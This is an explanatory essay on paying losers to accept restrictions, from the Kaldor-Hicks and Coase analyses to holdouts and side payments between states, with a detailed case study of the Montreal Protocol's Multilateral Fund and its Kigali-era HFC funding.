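# Compensation and Side Payments for Accepting Restrictions

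## Why losers are paid, and when payment can win their consent

Compensation and side payments are ways of paying people, firms or states to accept a limit on something they profit from. Governments use them when they close a harmful industry, and states use them when a treaty would cost some members far more than the rest. In both cases, the payments address the problem that a restriction can help many people a little but cost a few people a lot, and the few can often block it. Those few have good reason to organise, lobby and go to court, while each of the many has too little at stake to bother. *Resistance to Reform* (Fernandez and Rodrik, 1991) gives this as one of the usual explanations for why governments fail to adopt policies whose gains exceed their losses.

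Britain's Corn Laws, for example, were tariffs on imported grain that kept bread expensive and farmland profitable until Parliament repealed them in 1846. Irwin and Chepeliev, in *The Economic Consequences of Sir Robert Peel*, estimate that repeal left the top 10 percent of earners, who also had the most political power, worse off and the other 90 percent better off.

Payment is one way to overcome opposition from such a minority, and governments have tried it in several forms. Under the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty on chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, a Multilateral Fund reimburses developing countries for the cost of switching to substitutes. When Germany gave up nuclear power, it paid the plants' owners what its courts required. For its exit from coal, it negotiated payments with some operators and held auctions for others. Many governments have also bought fishing boats and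 licences to retire them.

### Terms, and three reasons to pay

Compensation is payment for some or all of a loss caused by a restriction, whether or not the loser agreed to it. A side payment is money or another benefit given to a party to get it to join an agreement it would otherwise refuse. One transfer can be both. A buyout is the purchase and retirement of the equipment, licence or right that someone needs to carry on the restricted activity.

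An entitlement is what existing law or treaties let a party keep doing, or be compensated for losing, before anyone strikes a bargain. Entitlements can change. Barrett (1999), in *International Cooperation and the International Commons*, recounts how Iceland extended its claim over the surrounding fishing grounds from three miles to four in 1930, then to 12, 50 and, in 1975, 200 miles. Other states eventually recognised the claim as compatible with changing custom. Under the new rule, Iceland could keep foreign boats out of waters once open to them without owing their owners anything.

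Governments pay losers for three reasons, which public debate tends to confuse. Sometimes the law requires payment because a constitution protects property. A court then sets the sum, and the loser's consent does not matter. Sometimes a government pays because it thinks doing so is fair, for instance to people who built their working lives around an activity that the state used to encourage. And sometimes it pays to win the losers' agreement, because it cannot impose the restriction or could do so only slowly and at some risk.

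The reason for paying losers determines how much to pay them. If the reason is a legal duty, the amount is what a court would award. Fairness might call for more than that for a miner and less for a shareholder. If the aim is to win the other side's agreement, the amount depends on what it would lose by saying yes and what would happen to it if it said no, regardless of what it deserves.

### Whether the gainers could afford to pay

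The first question about paying losers is whether the gains would cover the payment, which comes before whether they should receive it. In 1939 the economists Nicholas Kaldor and John Hicks proposed the test now named after them. As Feldman explains in *Kaldor-Hicks compensation*, a change passes if the winners could in theory compensate the losers and still come out ahead. A restriction that costs a firm 100 passes if it is worth 150 to the public, but fails if it is worth only 80.

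The test does not require anyone to compensate the losers. Kaldor's example was the repeal of the Corn Laws, and he thought that whether to compensate the landlords was a political question on which economists had no special authority. Economists therefore distinguish a Pareto improvement, which leaves nobody worse off, from a potential one, which would leave nobody worse off if the losers were compensated. A landlord who loses from a potential improvement has no reason to vote for it.

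*The Foundations of Welfare Economics* (Hicks, 1939) also explained how to measure the loss when a firm closes. Its owners and workers lose the difference between what they earned there and what they could earn elsewhere. Turnover is therefore the wrong measure, and so is forgone profit (the profit a party would have earned without the restriction) if the owners can use the same money and staff profitably elsewhere. Hicks counted the customers' loss too, though customers seldom take part in the negotiation.

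In 1941 Tibor Scitovsky showed that when a change shifts relative prices, both the change and its reversal can pass the test. Feldman notes that this contradiction does not arise when relative prices don't change. It therefore matters little when a government closes a few fishing grounds, but more when it restricts a major source of energy.

### Who pays whom

The Kaldor-Hicks test does not settle which side should pay the other. Coase (1960), in *The Problem of Social Cost*, argued that if bargaining cost nothing, the choice would not affect how much of the harmful activity went on. In his example, a rancher's cattle stray onto a neighbouring farm, and adding a third steer to a herd of two destroys another $3 worth of crops each year. If the law makes the rancher liable, the rancher must pay the farmer $3 to keep the third steer. If it does not, the farmer will offer up to $3 for the rancher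 to keep only two, and the rancher gives up that money by keeping three. Either way, the third steer costs the rancher $3, so the rancher keeps it only if it earns more than that, and the herd is the same size whoever the law requires to pay.

Coase also gave the example of a rancher who is liable for $3 of damage to a field that brings the farmer a net $2. The rancher would pay anything under $3 for the farmer to leave the field unplanted, and the farmer would accept anything over $2. The price they agree on within that range depends on how well each bargains.

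The total payment depends on what the payer expects to happen without a deal. A farmer with no right to damages who expects three steers would pay up to $6 to be rid of them all. A farmer who expects four would pay up to $9, the price of a fence. Coase conceded that the rancher might enlarge the herd beforehand to collect more. This is an early description of moral hazard, the incentive to expand or prolong a harmful activity in order to be paid to stop.

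Bargaining has costs, and Coase called it very unrealistic to assume otherwise. The parties have to find each other, negotiate, draw up a contract and check that everyone keeps to it. When those costs exceed the gains from a deal, nobody makes the deal, and the initial assignment of legal rights decides the outcome. Coase saw direct regulation as one alternative, especially for nuisances like smoke that affect many people.

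Medema (2020) separates two claims in the theorem. If the parties are rational and can bargain freely, the result will be efficient whoever holds the rights at the start. It will be the same result in each case only under extra assumptions, including that people's wealth does not limit the values they can express. A poor village that owns the right to clean air might refuse any sum a factory could offer, but if the factory owns the right to pollute, the same village might be unable to raise enough to stop it. According to Feldman's survey, the sum a person would pay to obtain a change also generally differs from the sum they would demand to give it up, and in Feldman's example the demand is larger. People who already hold an entitlement are therefore likely to ask more for it than they would have paid to acquire it.

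### The acceptance price

The acceptance price is the smallest payment that leaves a party no worse off if it agrees than if it refuses.

Call the party that carries on the harmful activity the holder, and let L be its loss if it has to stop. If the holder refuses to make a deal, the government may impose the restriction anyway. Let q be the probability of that, and let c be the award the holder would then get from a court or under a statute. Refusing therefore costs the holder q(L − c) on average. Accepting a payment P costs it L − P. The holder does at least as well by accepting when L − P is no larger than q(L − c), which rearranges to:

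P ≥ (1 − q)L + qc

Now take the payer, who gains B if the activity stops. By waiting, the payer gets q(B − c) on average. By paying, it gets B − P. So the most it will offer is:

P ≤ (1 − q)B + qc

Suppose L is 100, B is 150 and c is 30.

| Chance that the government imposes the restriction anyway (q) | Least the holder accepts | Most the payer offers | Room for a deal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 150 | 50 |
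| 0.3 | 79 | 114 | 35 |
| 0.6 | 58 | 78 | 20 |
| 0.9 | 37 | 42 | 5 |
| 1 | 30 | 30 | 0 |

With no threat of compulsion, the price lies between 100 and 150. At a 60 percent chance of compulsion (q = 0.6), it lies between 58 and 78. If the two sides agree on the midpoint, the payment falls from 125 to 68, so a credible threat to legislate saves the payer a lot of money. At q = 1, the restriction will be imposed whether or not the two sides agree, and only the award of 30 is left to settle.

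The value of the threat depends on the award. If courts would grant the holder its full loss, so that c is also 100, the holder's acceptance price is 100 at every value of q, and the threat does not lower it. A strong property right therefore keeps the holder's price up. If the holder has no right to an award, the range at q = 0.6 falls to between 40 and 60.

The room for a deal is (1 − q)(B − L), so a deal is possible only if the restriction's benefit exceeds the holder's loss. If B were 80 instead of 150, the payer's ceiling at q = 0.6 would be 50, below the holder's 58, and there would be no deal. That would be the right outcome, since stopping would destroy more value than it created. But the payer might still legislate. It would gain 80 and pay 30, leaving it 50 better off, while the holder would be 70 worse off. Low awards therefore make restrictions cheap for the payer, including some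 that fail the Kaldor-Hicks test.

These results rest on simplifying assumptions:

- Neither side minds risk. A holder who does mind it would take less than 58 at q = 0.6, because the deal removes a gamble.
- Going to court is free. If each side would otherwise spend 5 fighting over the award, then even at q = 1 there is something to share, and any settlement between 25 and 35 suits both.
- Moving money is free. If taxes do enough damage elsewhere in the economy that each unit paid really costs the public 1.2, the ceiling at q = 0 drops from 150 to 125. At a cost of 1.5 per unit it drops to 100, and the room for a deal is gone.

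The two sides also have to agree about q, the chance of compulsion, and often they do not. Suppose the holder puts it at 20 percent and the payer puts it at 80 percent. The holder then wants at least 86, and the payer will offer no more than 54. Each thinks the other is bluffing. Both would gain from a deal, but they won't reach one until an election or a court ruling brings their estimates closer together.

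### Why worthwhile bargains fail

Payment can also fail because the holder knows its own costs and the payer does not. Suppose half of all firms would lose 60 by closing and the other half would lose 140. The payer gains 150 from each closure and must offer every firm the same amount, with no threat of compulsion. Every closure is worthwhile, since the payer gains more than the firm loses. Offering 140 would close every firm but leave the payer only 10 on each. Offering 60 would close half of them and leave 90 on each, an average of 45 across all firms. The payer therefore does better with the low offer, and half the worthwhile closures never happen. Asking firms what they would lose does not help much, since all of them have reason to answer 140.

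When the payer needs everyone's consent, the last owner to sign has the most bargaining power. Suppose ten owners would each lose 10 by stopping, and the payer gains 150 only if all ten stop. Once nine have been paid 10 each, the tenth can hold out for nearly 150, because the payer can't recover the 90 already spent. All ten can foresee this, so none wants to sell early. The problem is smaller if nine closures are enough, or if the government can compel the holdouts to stop.

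A promise to pay later may also be worth little. In *Why Not a Political Coase Theorem?* (2003), the economist Daron Acemoglu asked why societies do not bargain their way to efficient policies and then share the gains. He argued that those who hold power cannot bind their own future conduct, because no outside party can enforce the state's promises. A company that scraps its plant this year in return for instalments over the next ten loses its bargaining power at the start. If it sees a one in four chance that a later government will cancel the whole sum, it will want a promise of 133 to make up for a loss of 100. At a two in five chance it will want 167. A government that fully intends to pay will count all 167 as a cost and refuse the deal, because it would gain only 150. Paying everything at once removes this risk for the company, but the government then risks the company taking the money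 and later resuming the activity.

Some laboratory evidence supports the argument. In an experiment reported in *The Political Coase Theorem*, Galiani, Torrens and Yanguas varied how far players could commit themselves to a deal. More scope for commitment led to better outcomes for the group, even when only some players had it. The experiment isolates commitment from the other obstacles, which is seldom possible in real cases, though its players were not governments.

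#### When nobody knows who will lose

Fernandez and Rodrik identified a different obstacle, one that arises even if everyone is rational and indifferent to risk. For example, in a group of 100 people, 60 might work in a sector that a reform would shrink and 40 in a sector that it would help. The 40 already in the growing sector would gain 0.2 each. Of the 60, 20 would move successfully into the growing sector and also gain 0.2 each, while the other 40 would lose 0.2 each. The reform would produce a net gain and leave 60 of the 100 better off, so it would pass in a vote with full information.

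But the 60 do not know which of them will be the 20 who gain. Each has a one-in-three chance of gaining 0.2 and a two-in-three chance of losing 0.2, an expected loss of about 0.067. All 60 therefore vote no, and the reform fails by 60 to 40.

Voters can also make the opposite error, and sometimes pass a reform that most of them come to regret. They can repeal it once they find out how they fared, but if they reject a reform they never learn how they would have fared, so it stays rejected. Fernandez and Rodrik conclude that this asymmetry favours the status quo. They point to Taiwan and South Korea in the early 1960s, Chile in the 1970s and Turkey in the 1980s, where authoritarian governments opened up trade against the wishes of business, which later became the policy's firmest defender. Antonio Ciccone's 2004 comment on their article, *Resistance to Reform*, qualifies the argument by pointing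 out that people move into the activities a reform favours and will then vote to keep it, even if they would have rejected it with full knowledge beforehand. Reforms that pass may therefore last longer than the original model implies.

The 60 winners gain 12 in total, enough to give the 40 losers their 8 and leave 4 over. But Fernandez and Rodrik warn that the later majority would have an incentive to renege. Once everyone knows where they stand, the 60 winners can outvote the 40 losers and stop the payments, and the workers can foresee this. Paying before the vote would avoid the problem. It would take about 0.067 for each of the 60 people who are unsure whether they will gain, or 4 in all, which the 40 people sure of gaining could cover out of their 8. However, a third of the recipients would turn out not to have needed the money.

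#### When the payers wait for each other

So far the payer has been a single party that can raise the money. Suppose instead that five payers would each gain 30 and the holder's price is 100. Together they would gain 150, so the purchase is worth making. If each puts in 20, each comes out 10 ahead.

If one of them drops out, the other four can still buy at 25 each and come out 5 ahead. The one who left pays nothing and gains the full 30, which is 20 more than he would gain by contributing. If two drop out, the remaining three would each have to pay more than 33 for something worth 30 to them, so they won't buy it. A group of four payers is therefore stable, but a group of five is not. The five may wait a long time for each other to pay, because each would like to be the one left outside.

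The five payers could agree in advance that none of them pays unless all do. This would work if they meant it. But once one refuses to pay, the other four are better off going ahead than letting the deal fail, and the one refusing knows it. Within a country, the government solves this problem by taxing all five, but nobody can do that when the payers are countries.

### Side payments between states

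Research on environmental treaties is largely about this last difficulty. Carraro and Siniscalco, in *Strategies for the International Protection of the Environment*, modelled countries that each decide whether to join an agreement to cut pollution. A group of signatories holds together only if membership is profitable and no member would do better by leaving and benefiting from the others' cuts for free. They found that such groups exist but are small. The signatories can use their gains to pay others to join, but according to the published 1993 article this requires some form of commitment, because a country that was willing to sign at the outset may otherwise prefer to leave once others have joined. With enough commitment, every country might cooperate.

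Barrett is even more sceptical. Coase's bargain needs clear rights and someone to enforce the contract, and states have no such enforcer. If cooperation yields an overall gain, negotiators can always find side payments that make every country better off than it would be with no agreement, but Barrett thinks enforcing the agreement is harder. Where members must enforce a treaty themselves, with threats they would be willing to carry out, side payments alone have almost no effect on how much cooperation the treaty can sustain.

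The Montreal Protocol included payments and it worked, but in Barrett's reading the payments replaced one problem with another. Once rich countries had agreed to cut their own use of ozone-depleting chemicals, the hard task was getting them to keep paying poor countries to do the same. The threat of trade restrictions against countries that stayed out held the treaty together. That threat was believable because members had their own reason to carry it out, since production would otherwise have moved to non-members.

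Other work gives payment a larger role. In *Coasian Bargaining in World Politics*, Kennard, Krainin and Ramsay model bargaining between states and show that cooperation without side payments is generally inefficient, however much international institutions reduce the other costs of reaching a deal. This is compatible with Barrett's argument, because payments can be necessary without being sufficient. *Side Payments in World Politics* argues that they work only if they are credible, which requires the kind of binding agreement that states find hard to make.

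Differences between countries also matter. According to Fuentes Albero and Rubio Jorge, in *Can International Environmental Cooperation Be Bought?*, such differences change little as long as countries do not use side payments. Finus and McGinty (2015), in *The Anti-paradox of Cooperation*, find that they can be an asset. They were responding to a result associated with Barrett, that cooperation is often hardest to achieve where it would bring the largest gains. The intuition is that countries with the same costs and benefits have little to trade, whereas a country that suffers badly from pollution but can cut it only at great expense has good reason to pay one that hardly suffers and can cut it cheaply.

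These results are theoretical and depend on how each model treats commitment, but they suggest that designers of such a scheme should work out how to enforce contributions before they negotiate the amount. Barrett criticised the negotiators of the Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 climate treaty, for haggling over targets before they had settled what they could enforce. Negotiators of a side payment can easily make the same mistake by arguing over the amount first, though the deal is more likely to fail because a contributor stops contributing.

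### The objection to paying those who cause harm

Many people think it is wrong to pay a polluter to stop polluting. The victims have already suffered the damage, and as taxpayers they also pay the compensation. A competitor that cleaned up early at its own expense gets nothing, while the largest payments tend to go to those who profited most from the harm.

Coase replied that harm is reciprocal. Protecting the farmer's crops hurts the rancher, just as the cattle hurt the farmer, and the sensible aim is to avoid the greater loss. This is a good argument about costs, but it doesn't answer the objection, which is about responsibility, because someone can accept every number in Coase's example and still think the rancher should have built a fence.

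Hicks gave more weight to whether losers deserve compensation. He thought it could sometimes be refused, either because the losers do not deserve much consideration or because they should have allowed for the risk. The second ground is strong when a company invests in a plant after scientists have established the damage it does and ministers have begun to talk of a ban. Such a company is betting that the ban will not come. But Hicks warned against always treating this ground as decisive. Most past reforms had gone through without compensation, and in his words progress had "accumulated a roll of victims, sufficient to give all sound policy a bad name". People who expect to lose without compensation will fight the next reform, however good it is.

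Another, practical reply is that if the payer has no power to compel, the harm will continue without payment, and the victims will suffer most from a refusal on principle. This reply depends on the payer lacking that power. In the worked example, a payment of 100 is defensible at q = 0, where it is the least that will stop the harm. At q = 0.9 the holder would settle for 37, and the other 63 would be a gift. A government that could easily legislate but chooses to pay full price cannot justify the difference as the cost of agreement. It has to argue that the holder deserves the money or that the law requires it.

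The party that receives the money is not always the wrongdoer. A treaty may ask a poor country to give up something that richer countries used freely for decades, to repair damage that those richer countries mostly caused. The moral argument then favours payment, as it did in the Montreal Protocol, where rich countries covered poor countries' costs of compliance. Barrett argues that threatening a poor country with trade sanctions would not by itself be fair, since it may have little interest in the problem, and he counts the payments among the things that made the Protocol's threat acceptable.

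## Reimbursing the cost of switching: the Montreal Protocol's Multilateral Fund

The Montreal Protocol of September 1987 at first limited only chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), used in refrigerators, spray cans and insulating foam, and halons, used in fire extinguishers. Rich countries agreed to halve their output of CFCs, while developing countries could keep increasing their use for some years before the limits applied to them. Zhao and Ortolano note in *The Chinese Government's Role in Implementing Multilateral Environmental Agreements* that the treaty contained no specific promise of money or technology to help developing countries switch.

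China's ministries disagreed about signing the Montreal Protocol. The chemical ministry feared that newly built CFC plants would have to close, and the State Planning Commission thought China lacked the money and skills to switch. The Ministry of Light Industry, which supervised refrigerator makers, wanted to join to protect exports, because the treaty barred members from trading CFCs and products containing them with non-members. The ministries eventually agreed that China would not sign until the treaty guaranteed financial and technical aid to developing countries. India, which also expected to make far more CFCs, lobbied alongside China for an international fund. Both countries argued that rich countries had caused most of the ozone damage and that China and India had to deal with poverty and disease first.

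Their bargaining power came mainly from the CFCs they might produce and use later. According to the Ozone Secretariat's *Report of the 2nd Meeting of the Parties to the Montreal Protocol* (1990), the treaty's existing members already accounted for over 90 percent of production and consumption. But Mostafa Tolba, head of the UN Environment Programme, told that meeting, held in London in June 1990, that two of the countries still outside the treaty had over a third of the world's people. He said there could be no meaningful treaty without incentives for such countries to skip the CFC stage of industrial growth.

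The London meeting created the Multilateral Fund with a budget of $160 million for 1991 to 1993, plus another $80 million if China and India joined. Britain pledged at least $9 million, rising to $15 million if other major consumers joined. One large donor insisted that the Fund set no precedent for other problems, and the Ozone Secretariat's *Decision II/8*, which set up the Fund, contains a similar clause.

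China deposited its accession on 14 June 1991 (Ozone Secretariat, *Report of the 3rd Meeting of the Parties to the Montreal Protocol*, 1991). Within days the parties raised the Fund's budget to $200 million, as the British government told Parliament (Hansard, 1991). India did not join until June 1992.

Donors were slow to pay what they had promised. By June 1991 the Fund had received $12.7 million. The Ozone Secretariat's *Report of the 4th Meeting of the Parties* records a speaker's complaint at the 1992 meeting that a great many countries had failed to pay. By December 1994 the Fund was nearly $10 million short of what it needed for eligible projects. Zhao and Ortolano report that specialists suspected donors of easing off on payments once developing countries had ratified. Barrett saw the same weakness in the whole arrangement.

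### Who pays, who decides and who qualifies

An Article 5 country is a developing country that used less than 0.3 kg of the original controlled chemicals per person per year. These countries, which now number 144, get later deadlines and can apply to the Fund. At the London meeting, a delegate from one developing country outside the treaty complained that it used too much of the chemicals to qualify for help, though it was hardly rich.

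The donors are the treaty's other members, and their shares are based on the scale states use to divide the UN budget. The Ozone Secretariat's *Decision XXXV/1* sets out the calculation for 2024 to 2026. The United States pays 22 percent, and every other donor's UN share is multiplied by about 1.69 so that the total comes to 100 percent. Japan's 8.0 percent becomes 13.6, and Germany's 6.1 becomes 10.4. The annual contributions were $38.5 million for the United States, $23.8 million for Japan and $14,842 for Andorra. A donor may meet up to a fifth of its share through projects it runs directly with a recipient.

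An Executive Committee of seven donor countries and seven Article 5 countries spends the money. If it cannot reach consensus, a decision needs two thirds of the votes, including a majority of each group, so neither side can outvote the other. The same rule applies to the treaty's members as a whole. *Summary of the 48th meeting of the Open-ended Working Group* (Sollberger, Chasek and Laurens, 2026) reports that the members had never used it by July 2026, when a dispute over seats on another committee nearly forced a first vote.

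A country that wants money first draws up a country programme. In it, the government commits to the treaty's limits, estimates how much of each chemical its industries use, and sets out the laws and the office that will reduce that use. UN agencies and the World Bank then help companies prepare projects and supervise the work.

In the early years the Committee approved projects factory by factory. The flaw was that one foam maker could take the money and convert while a competitor opened a new line using CFCs. China, for example, had been receiving money for projects for several years by 1996, but that year its production of ozone-depleting chemicals was 94 percent above the target in its own country programme, and its consumption was 65 percent above.

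In the mid-1990s the Fund began to pay by sector. A government promises to keep a whole industry, such as halons, under a ceiling that falls each year, and the Committee releases each year's instalment only if the country has met the previous target. China started with halons in 1998 and extended the approach to CFC production, car air conditioning, solvents, tobacco and foam. *The Multilateral Fund and China's Compliance with the Montreal Protocol* concludes that paying by sector was far more effective because it closed the loopholes. In more recent agreements, covering the chemicals that replaced CFCs, the Committee has asked for a tenth of the money for refrigeration servicing to be held back until the plan's last year.

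### Pricing a factory conversion

The Fund pays "agreed incremental costs", meaning the extra cost of complying compared with carrying on as before, minus any savings. The costs are "agreed" because the Committee has to accept the figure.

A hypothetical factory uses 50 tonnes of CFC-11 a year to blow bubbles into insulating foam. It plans to switch to a hydrocarbon, which is cheaper but flammable. The factory will need new machines, better ventilation and trained staff, and will spend more on other ingredients and electricity. The Fund covers higher running costs only for a limited time, here two years, and subtracts the factory's savings over the same period.

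| Item | Amount ($) |
|---|---|
| New equipment, fire safety and training | 500,000 |
| Dearer ingredients and electricity, 90,000 a year for two years | +180,000 |
| Cheaper blowing agent, 40,000 a year for two years | −80,000 |
| Incremental cost | 600,000 |
| Deduction for a foreign owner's 15 percent stake | −90,000 |
| Eligible cost | 510,000 |

The Committee then compares the price with a ceiling for the industry. In the 1990s the ceiling for rigid foam was $7.83 per kilogram of CFC eliminated, or $391,500 for 50,000 kg. The company has to pay the other $118,500 itself or submit a cheaper plan.

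This price does not depend on what the owner would demand. If the new foam sells less well than the old, the Fund does not cover the lost profit. After two years, the company itself must pay the $50,000 a year in higher running costs. It may still accept, because it expects its government to ban CFCs anyway, and if it had refused the Fund's money, it would then have to pay for the whole conversion.

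The method has two advantages for donors. The price of a foaming machine is much easier to check than a claim about future profits, and a company with high profits from CFCs gets no more than a struggling one with the same equipment. The main weakness is that applicants can overstate the quantity of chemicals used. Zhao and Ortolano found that China's industrial ministries had an incentive to do this for their factories to qualify for more money, and until 1997 the national environment agency had no local staff assigned to check them.

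The rule also restricts what a recipient can do with its industry. India Environment Portal's *Monkeying with money* describes an Indian institute's plan to make HFC-134a, a CFC substitute, by its own process for $2.8 million. The Fund's staff found the plan ineligible because it would create a new plant rather than replace an old one. From the donors' point of view this was correct, since a plant that never used CFCs has no switching costs. Indian critics objected that the Fund would pay for technology bought from multinationals but would not help create a competitor to them.

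They also thought the sums were far too small. Development Alternatives' *The Montreal Protocol the first decade of the first global environmental agreement* put the net cost of India's country programme at about $1.6 billion, when the Fund had approved about $24 million in four years. The comparison is a little unfair, since it sets four years of grants against the cost of the whole programme, but it suggests how much a country's estimate of its costs could differ from the Committee's.

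Paying by the kilogram gives very small users too little money, because a Pacific island that imports a few tonnes of refrigerant still needs a licensing system, an office to run it and customs training. Cuba and others raised this complaint again in July 2026.

### Paying chemical plants to close

The calculation works for a factory that can keep operating with a different chemical, but a plant that makes CFCs usually cannot do this. Making a substitute may require a new plant, and if the country already has enough of the substitute, the old plant closes without being replaced.

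The Fund came closer to paying for lost profits when it compensated countries for closing production plants early, which is on its list of eligible costs. Consultants audited the plants and estimated what they could have earned before the treaty's deadline. The Committee and the government then negotiated a round sum for the whole national industry. In 1999 the Committee agreed to pay China $150 million and India $82 million, in instalments, to end CFC production. In 2013 it agreed to pay China up to $385 million to stop making hydrochlorofluorocarbons (HCFCs), which deplete ozone less than CFCs and had replaced them in many uses.

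These were large payments to a small number of companies, and the case for them was mostly practical. Only a few dozen plants supplied CFCs to thousands of workshops, so cutting production would raise the price and give even workshops that had never heard of the Fund a reason to switch. In China, more than 1,000 small foam makers had received no money by the late 1990s, and many knew of neither the Fund nor the limits on CFCs.

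### What the Fund has cost and achieved

Donors refill the Fund every three years. The budget includes new contributions and whatever is left from before.

| Years | New contributions ($ million) | Carried over, with interest ($ million) | Total ($ million) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1991–1993 | 240 | – | 240 |
| 1994–1996 | 455 | 55 | 510 |
| 1997–1999 | 466 | 74 | 540 |
| 2000–2002 | 440 | 35.7 | 475.7 |
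| 2003–2005 | 474 | 99 | 573 |
| 2006–2008 | 400.4 | 69.6 | 470 |
| 2009–2011 | 400 | 90 | 490 |
| 2012–2014 | 400 | 50 | 450 |
| 2015–2017 | 437.5 | 70 | 507.5 |
| 2018–2020 | 500 | 40 | 540 |
| 2021–2023 | 475 | 65 | 540 |
| 2024–2026 | 525.6 | 439.4 | 965 |
| 2027–2029 | 360 | 335 | 695 |

The figures up to 2026 come from the *Assessment of the Funding Requirement for the Replenishment of the Multilateral Fund* (2026) by the Technology and Economic Assessment Panel, the treaty's expert body on costs. The Fund's own figure for the first three years is $160 million, which was the budget before China and India joined.

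The Multilateral Fund's *Pioneering environmental change* reports that between 1991 and 2025 donors pledged $5.14 billion and the Committee approved $4.49 billion, of which the Fund has paid out $3.90 billion. It also counts 10,584 projects up to June 2026, 86 percent of them complete. The projects eliminated 510,094 ODP tonnes of production and consumption, a unit that weights each chemical by the damage it does to ozone relative to CFC-11. The approved funding works out to about $8.80 per ODP-weighted kilogram. The cost of protecting ozone was somewhat lower, because the total includes spending on newer chemicals that do not harm the ozone layer.

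Apart from minor exemptions, Article 5 countries have stopped using CFCs, halons and three other groups of chemicals. They should stop using HCFCs by 2030. Worldwide, the treaty's members have phased out 99.5 percent of ozone-depleting substances.

The Fund's climate claim deserves more caution. CFCs are also powerful greenhouse gases, and the Fund says it has avoided emissions at seven cents per tonne of carbon dioxide equivalent. That figure gives the Fund sole credit for all 51.1 billion tonnes that developing countries avoided between 1995 and 2021. The same page gives 2.2 billion tonnes for the chemicals they actually phased out between 1991 and 2021. On that basis the price would be nearer $2 a tonne, which is still very cheap.

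### Paying for a second switch

Many factories that stopped using CFCs and HCFCs switched to hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), often with the Fund's money. HFCs do not damage the ozone layer, but they trap a great deal of heat. In October 2016, in Kigali, the parties agreed to cut HFCs too. They also agreed that a company that had already converted to HFCs would be eligible for funding to convert again, on the same terms as a company converting for the first time.

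In a sense, this meant paying twice for the same factory, but the company had done what the treaty required, and a refusal would have punished companies that converted early. It would also have given every company a reason to delay its next conversion until it was sure the substitute would last. The cost fell on donors who, in the 1990s, had paid for the cheapest available substitute without counting its effect on the climate.

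Most Article 5 countries had to freeze their HFC use in 2024 and must cut it to 10 percent below a baseline by 2029 and 30 percent below by 2035. Ten others, including India, Saudi Arabia and Iran, have until 2028 to freeze theirs. By April 2026, 125 of the 144 Article 5 countries had ratified the Kigali Amendment. The Ozone Secretariat's *Kigali Amendment* (2026) reports that the Fund has approved first-stage plans for 91 countries, worth $174.5 million, and that HFC production and consumption in Article 5 countries began to fall in 2023.

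The baseline is generous because it adds 65 percent of a country's earlier HCFC baseline to its HFC use in the reference years, to leave room for factories still switching from HCFCs to HFCs. A country that used 100 units of HFCs in those years and had an HCFC baseline of 100 would have an HFC baseline of 165. A 10 percent cut would lower its limit to 148.5, so if it uses 120, it already complies. Both China and India report HFC production well below their first targets.

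In May 2026 the Panel estimated that the Fund would need $1.282 billion to $1.755 billion for 2027 to 2029. This consists of $451 million to $573 million to finish phasing out HCFCs, $702 million to $1.053 billion to cut HFCs, and $129 million for national offices and administration. Much of the range comes from the assumed cost per kilogram, which is lower if based on past projects' costs than if based on the Committee's ceilings, and from how much of the HFC work is done in these three years rather than later.

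The Panel measured the cuts from the baseline, as its instructions required, but at the July talks the donors Canada, Japan, the European Union and the United States wanted them measured from what countries actually use. Australia and the United States said the previous budget had far exceeded needs. The Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group, reports that the United States argued in 2025 that the Committee was unlikely to approve much more than half of that budget. China, Indonesia, Türkiye and Lebanon replied that their needs were growing and that the new budget should match the Panel's figures.

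The parties met in Kigali in November with a revised estimate of $1.230 billion to $1.692 billion before them, according to allAfrica's *Rwanda* (2026). They agreed on $695 million after talks that ran into the early hours of the last day. The Ozone Secretariat says the package consists of $360 million in new contributions and $335 million in unspent money, and calls it adequate. EcoPortal's *Las Partes aprobaron una reposición de 695 millones de dólares* (2026) reports that many delegates thought it did not reflect real needs.

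The $695 million total is 57 percent of the lowest estimate, and the new money is the smallest amount since the Fund's first three years, even before adjusting for inflation. Donors had some reason to give less, since about a third of the previous budget was going to be left over. Whether the total is enough depends on how fast countries can spend it. It may be enough if first-stage plans stay slow. But the Panel expects needs of $1.1 billion to $1.3 billion in the following three years, so a shortfall now would push more work into a period that is already expensive.

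The Committee has meanwhile started lending money to make it go further. In July 2026 it approved two revolving funds of about $22 million each, one for Thailand and one for Colombia, Ghana and Jordan. Companies borrow to make or install more efficient cooling equipment, and their repayments finance the next loans. Lending makes sense where the new equipment saves enough electricity to pay for itself, in which case the incremental cost, strictly calculated, might be close to zero.

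### How much of the success was due to the money

The Fund's payments were only one influence on developing countries. These countries also faced a ban on trade with non-members, had ten extra years to comply, and could increasingly buy good substitutes at a reasonable price. No experiment tested the treaty without the Fund, so evidence of the Fund's effect has to come from comparisons.

The timing supports the case that money mattered. The trade ban was in the treaty from 1987, but China and India stayed out and joined after the Fund was created. Zhao and Ortolano call the Fund a driving force in China's ratification, and they describe ministries and companies pressing the environment agency to write a country programme so that funding could begin. Their evidence comes largely from interviews with officials, many of whom ran the Fund's projects and may have seen the Fund as more central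 than others did. We also cannot say that the trade ban had been tried and had failed, because it took effect in stages and Chinese exporters had felt little of it by 1990.

Many other developing countries, including Brazil, Egypt, Kenya, Malaysia, Mexico, Nigeria and Thailand, had joined without a fund by the time of the London meeting. Some may have expected help to follow, but a grace period and continued access to trade seem to have been enough for them. The two holdouts had enormous home markets and could each have built a CFC industry without exporting.

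The availability of substitutes mattered at least as much as the Fund's money. In 1991, when the Fund had barely begun to spend, Mexico was removing CFCs from spray cans faster than some rich countries were. Methyl bromide, which Chinese farmers used widely as a pesticide, was harder to replace because the alternatives worked only on particular crops and pests. The parties added it to the treaty in 1992. China's agriculture ministry and state tobacco monopoly opposed that amendment, and China delayed ratification for about a decade, even though ratifying would have opened the way to more of the Fund's money.

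The grace period makes early compliance look more impressive than it was. China met its first limit on CFCs in 1999, but that limit was a freeze at the 1995 to 1997 average. That average followed years in which the economy grew by about 12 percent a year and CFC use rose with it. The real reductions came later, under the sector plans. The plans were not the only cause, because in 1997 China had also begun to involve local environmental bureaus, which inspected factories and checked the ministries' figures.

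The trade ban probably did more to keep countries in the protocol than to bring them in. Once nearly every state had joined, a country that left would have lost legal access to the chemicals as well as to grants. The parties can also restrict a member's trade. In November 2025 they suspended North Korea's right to trade in HCFCs with other parties, the first time they had done this to a member.

From the record, funding appears to have determined whether and roughly when China and India joined the Protocol, and cheap substitutes appear to have kept the cost low enough for donors to pay.

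The countries paying into the fund had also decided to stop making CFCs themselves, and their companies had alternatives to sell. These conditions made paying for the switch easier than it would be in most other harmful industries.

### The return of CFC-11

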